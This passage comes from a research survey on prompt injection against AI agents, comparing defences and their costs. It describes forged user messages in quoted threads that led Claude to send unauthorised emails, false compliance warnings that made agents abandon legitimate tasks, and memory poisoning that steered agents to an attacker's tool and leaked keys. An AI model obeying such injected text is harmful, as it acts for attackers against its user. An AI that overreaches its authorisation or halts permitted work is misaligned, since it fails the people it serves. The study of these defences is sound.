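These cases suggest that outside text may specify how to do a task that a principal has authorised, but can't add a new goal or recipient. This test allows the README's ordinary commands and the permit form's address field. It rules out the colleague's request to write to the vendor and the line in the Acme email about bank statements. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which monitors agents for injections, arrived at similar rules by summarising examples from a training set. These rules count as injections instructions to add tasks that depart from the user's intent, and requests to send information to an address unrelated to the main task.

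The test is unclear on a case from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), in which a user asks an agent to order the ingredients for a recipe. An instruction to bake at 350°F is harmless, though the recipe's author has no authority over the agent. But suppose the recipe page also contains an instruction to pay with one particular card from the user's account. This instruction adds no goal, since the user asked the agent to buy the ingredients, and no recipient, since the shop gets the money either way. Most users would still object, and Siu and colleagues call it a violation because only the user should choose the card.

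Their formal definition doesn't catch it, however. Let $H_a$ be 1 if an action serves the user's task and 0 otherwise, let $s$ be the source of the instruction behind the action, and let $S_{\text{auth}}$ be the set of authenticated sources. Among other conditions, a secure action must satisfy

$$H_a = 1 \;\land\; \big(s \in S_{\text{auth}} \,\lor\, H_a = 1\big)$$

The second part is meant to check the source, but it holds whenever the first part does, so the source never affects the result. Siu and colleagues state that paying with the named card serves the task, so this condition permits it. They wrote the exception to let users delegate to outside text, as with the recipe, but it also removed the check on the source. A developer could instead list the choices that always belong to the user, as ROPE does with its sensitive arguments, but the list would cover only choices the developer had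 thought of.

An email with new bank details for Acme also raises the question of whether "recipient" means the supplier or the account. If it means the supplier, the email only supplies a detail of an authorised payment. An experienced bookkeeper would take it to mean the account, treat the email as adding a new recipient, and phone Acme on a number already on file.

### What excess suspicion costs

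An agent could avoid all these judgements by ignoring every instruction from outside. It would lose little on most benchmarks, because their tool results contain few instructions except the attacker's. Each of the 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has at least one helpful instruction in outside text, at a point the agent must pass to finish. For example, a checkout page may require the agent to log in, and the site may then email it a one-time passcode. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted the same tasks by how much the user had left open. The user left an action open in 12, only some details in 30, and neither in 18.

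The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o. PromptGuard2, PIGuard and ProtectAI filter tool results, and Progent adjusts the agent's tool permissions as it works.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
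| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

Every defence that stopped most of the attacks also kept the agent from completing a large share of its tasks. Li and colleagues found that ProtectAI and PIGuard couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones, while CaMeL and DRIFT relied too heavily on plans made before the agent had read anything.

The zero for CaMeL partly reflects its setup. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on these tasks because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each set. Li and colleagues also instructed every agent to finish without asking for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. That makes the tasks easier to score, but it prevents agents from checking a doubtful instruction with the user, as a human assistant would.

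Meta SecAlign had the best balance, completing 55.0% of the harmless tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%. The Llama model it was trained from completed only 10.0%, so the training probably did more than teach it to resist injections, and may have made it more likely to use its tools. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave both models emails stating that the assistant was authorised to reply, when the user had asked only for something like a summary. Llama sent a reply 54.0% of the time and SecAlign 88.2%. When the emails said only that an automated reply would be fine, the rates were almost as high, at 49.8% and 85.1%.

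Suspicion of outside text also lets an attacker stop the agent's work without getting it to obey anything. When PromptGuard2 detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including whatever the agent needed from it. Its completion rate under attack fell to 20.8%.

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, studied this kind of sabotage using AgentAbstain, a benchmark of paired tasks. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other it has a genuine reason to hold back. Xiao added a false compliance warning to the versions in which the agent should act, placing it in a document, note or other free text that the agent would read. The official records were unchanged, so the right response was to check them if necessary and carry on. The warning reached the agent in 51 of 63 task pairs.

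With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed the clean task but failed the one with the false warning in 21.6% of pairs, GPT-5.4 in 27.5% and Gemini 3 Flash in 9.8%. Xiao then added a prompt telling the agents to put caution first and to stop at any sign of risk, and the rates rose to 64.7%, 41.2% and 86.3%. Gemini completed 96% of the clean tasks under both prompts, so an operator who tested the cautious prompt only on clean tasks would have missed the problem. GPT-5.4's completion rate on clean tasks fell from 88% to 71%, so the warning doesn't explain all of its failures.

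Misattribution doesn't seem to be the cause. In the document tasks, the warning was labelled as unverified and from an unauthenticated sender. In one transcript, DeepSeek noted that the file's own record showed approval and no restrictions, but still treated the warning as authoritative. The operator had told it in the prompt to stop at any warning, whoever wrote it.

Xiao's provenance condition covered 15 document tasks. Each record carried a trust label, and the agent had instructions not to stop for an unverified warning unless an official record or the content itself confirmed the risk. The table shows how often agents completed the task despite a false warning.

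| Model | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt | Labels and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from reversing the harm done by the cautious prompt. The labels were also guaranteed to be correct, whereas a real system would have to work them out. The checking rule may matter more than the labels, because forging the label on the warning hardly changed how often agents stopped (from 27% to 20% on GPT-5.4 and from 0% to 7% on Gemini, with no change on DeepSeek). The agents could still look up the official record. When Xiao altered that record as well, they stopped 93% to 100% of the time, which was correct because the record now showed a real hold.

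An agent that learns to discount warnings may also discount real ones. Xiao tested this with documents containing really confidential information. In publishing tasks, the checking rule reduced Gemini's leaks from four of seven cases to one, but GPT-5.4's rose from two to three. Seven cases per model are too few to show whether the rule reduces or increases leaks.

### Someone else's user

The word "user" in a transcript refers to a participant in that conversation, just as "my landlord" in a forwarded letter refers to the letter writer's landlord. If an agent reads a conversation between another agent and its user, the "user" in that text is somebody else. Agents' memory systems extract facts and preferences from what an agent reads and save them for later sessions. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, found that these systems often miss the difference between the agent's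 own user and a quoted one.

In their experiment, an agent reads a post on a social platform for agents. The post recommends a tool and quotes a conversation in which the publisher's user states a preference for it. The post identifies its publisher and does not falsely attribute anything to the reading agent's user. A GPT-5.6 model asked to screen such posts for malicious content passed all of them. But the reading agent's memory system often saves the preference as its own user's. When the agent later needs a tool of that kind, it finds a memory that looks like an instruction from its principal.

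Across five memory systems and six models, agents chose the attacker's tool 92.4% of the time on average. In a version that planted another preference and changed the tool's description to match it, agents also gave the tool sensitive information, such as an email address or access key, 69.6% of the time.

The stored entries show that the error arises when preferences are saved. The memory system Hindsight saved 99.0% of the planted preferences as its own user's, with no mention of the attacker. Mem0 did the same with 78.1% and A-MEM with 75.7%. When an A-MEM or Hindsight entry did name the right owner, agents chose the tool only about 9% of the time, roughly chance among ten tools, so they weren't knowingly following a stranger's wishes.

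Bu and colleagues added an attribution probe to test whether the memory systems misunderstood the posts or understood them and recorded them badly. While writing each entry, the system also had to label the "user" in it as "my owner" or "other". Mem0 chose "my owner" for 92.4% of entries, and A-MEM and Hindsight for 100%. Bu and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that the systems misunderstand who the user is, but the label refers to the new entry, not the original post. If the system has already left the publisher out of the entry, the label may only repeat the omission.

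In simpler cases, where the post either omitted the quoted conversation or presented the preference as the publishing agent's own, Mem0 recorded the correct owner more than 90% of the time. But the mistake doesn't depend on the word "user". Task briefs, feedback reports and reposted notes with no role labels still led agents to the attacker's tool in 51% to 100% of queries, depending on the memory system.

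As a defence, Bu and colleagues had software add a reminder before each memory update. The reminder named the current user and the publisher, and said that roles quoted in the post referred to other people. On the one model tested, this cut the average rate at which agents chose the attacker's tool from 94.3% to 32.4%. The rate fell to 6.4% with A-MEM but only to 54.6% with Mem0 and 57.3% with MemOS, so an accurate statement of who was speaking didn't reliably fix the attribution.

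Quotation can also mislead an agent in the middle of a task. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model write emails to an assistant whose user had authorised it only to read, and revise them after each failure. With these revisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% without them. The most common successful trick was to put a forged message from the user inside a quoted thread. In one case, Claude's reasoning described the forged permission as something the user had "explicitly stated". The mail server could have shown that the user never sent that message.

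### Records outside the model, or judgement inside it

Some argue that software outside the model must establish authority. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that external policy software control high-impact actions and that a system refuse by default when it can't tell where an instruction came from.

The best argument for this view comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who don't fully share it. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. In one possible world that is true, and in another a thief made it up, but the agent sees exactly the same text and has no way to check. It must therefore pay with the same probability $p$ in both:

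$$P(\text{pays the thief}) = p, \qquad P(\text{refuses the genuine claim}) = 1 - p$$

The rate at which the agent pays thieves and the rate at which it refuses genuine claims add up to 1, however intelligent the model is. An agent that pays only 5% of such thieves also refuses 95% of the genuine claims. Closer reading can't help, because nothing in the text distinguishes a thief's claim from a genuine one. The agent can tell them apart by checking for a signed message or an entry in an approvals database, or by asking the user. The proof doesn't show how often an agent will face claims it can't tell apart, which depends on what it can check.

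Software can also limit the harm a hostile page can do if the model misjudges it. In *L3M* (2026), a quarantined model reads bug reports for the agent that sorts them and can return only one of three preset words. Each call therefore gives the report's author at most $\log_2 3$ (about 1.6) bits of influence over the agent, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more.

The opposing view is that judging a delegation requires the model to understand the context. The colleague's email is a good example because one genuine sender made both requests in it, so a perfect record of origin would be identical for the tracker update and the note to the vendor. The two requests differ only in what the user meant, which users tend to express in a casual sentence. Even designs that enforce rules in software rely on a model to interpret the request, as CaMeL's planner and ROPE's router do. But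 a model that hasn't read the README can't judge whether the fourth step in it is part of installing the program.

Strict isolation also discards true information. If the head of department did approve the refund, an agent that is forbidden to act on anything in the email will withhold money the claimant is owed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose combining the two approaches. The model would identify which facts an action depends on, and software would check them against records that the sender can't alter. For the refund, the model would identify that it depends on the approval, and the software would look the approval up. A stranger's README usually has no such record to check, so the practical substitute is to run the script on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing.
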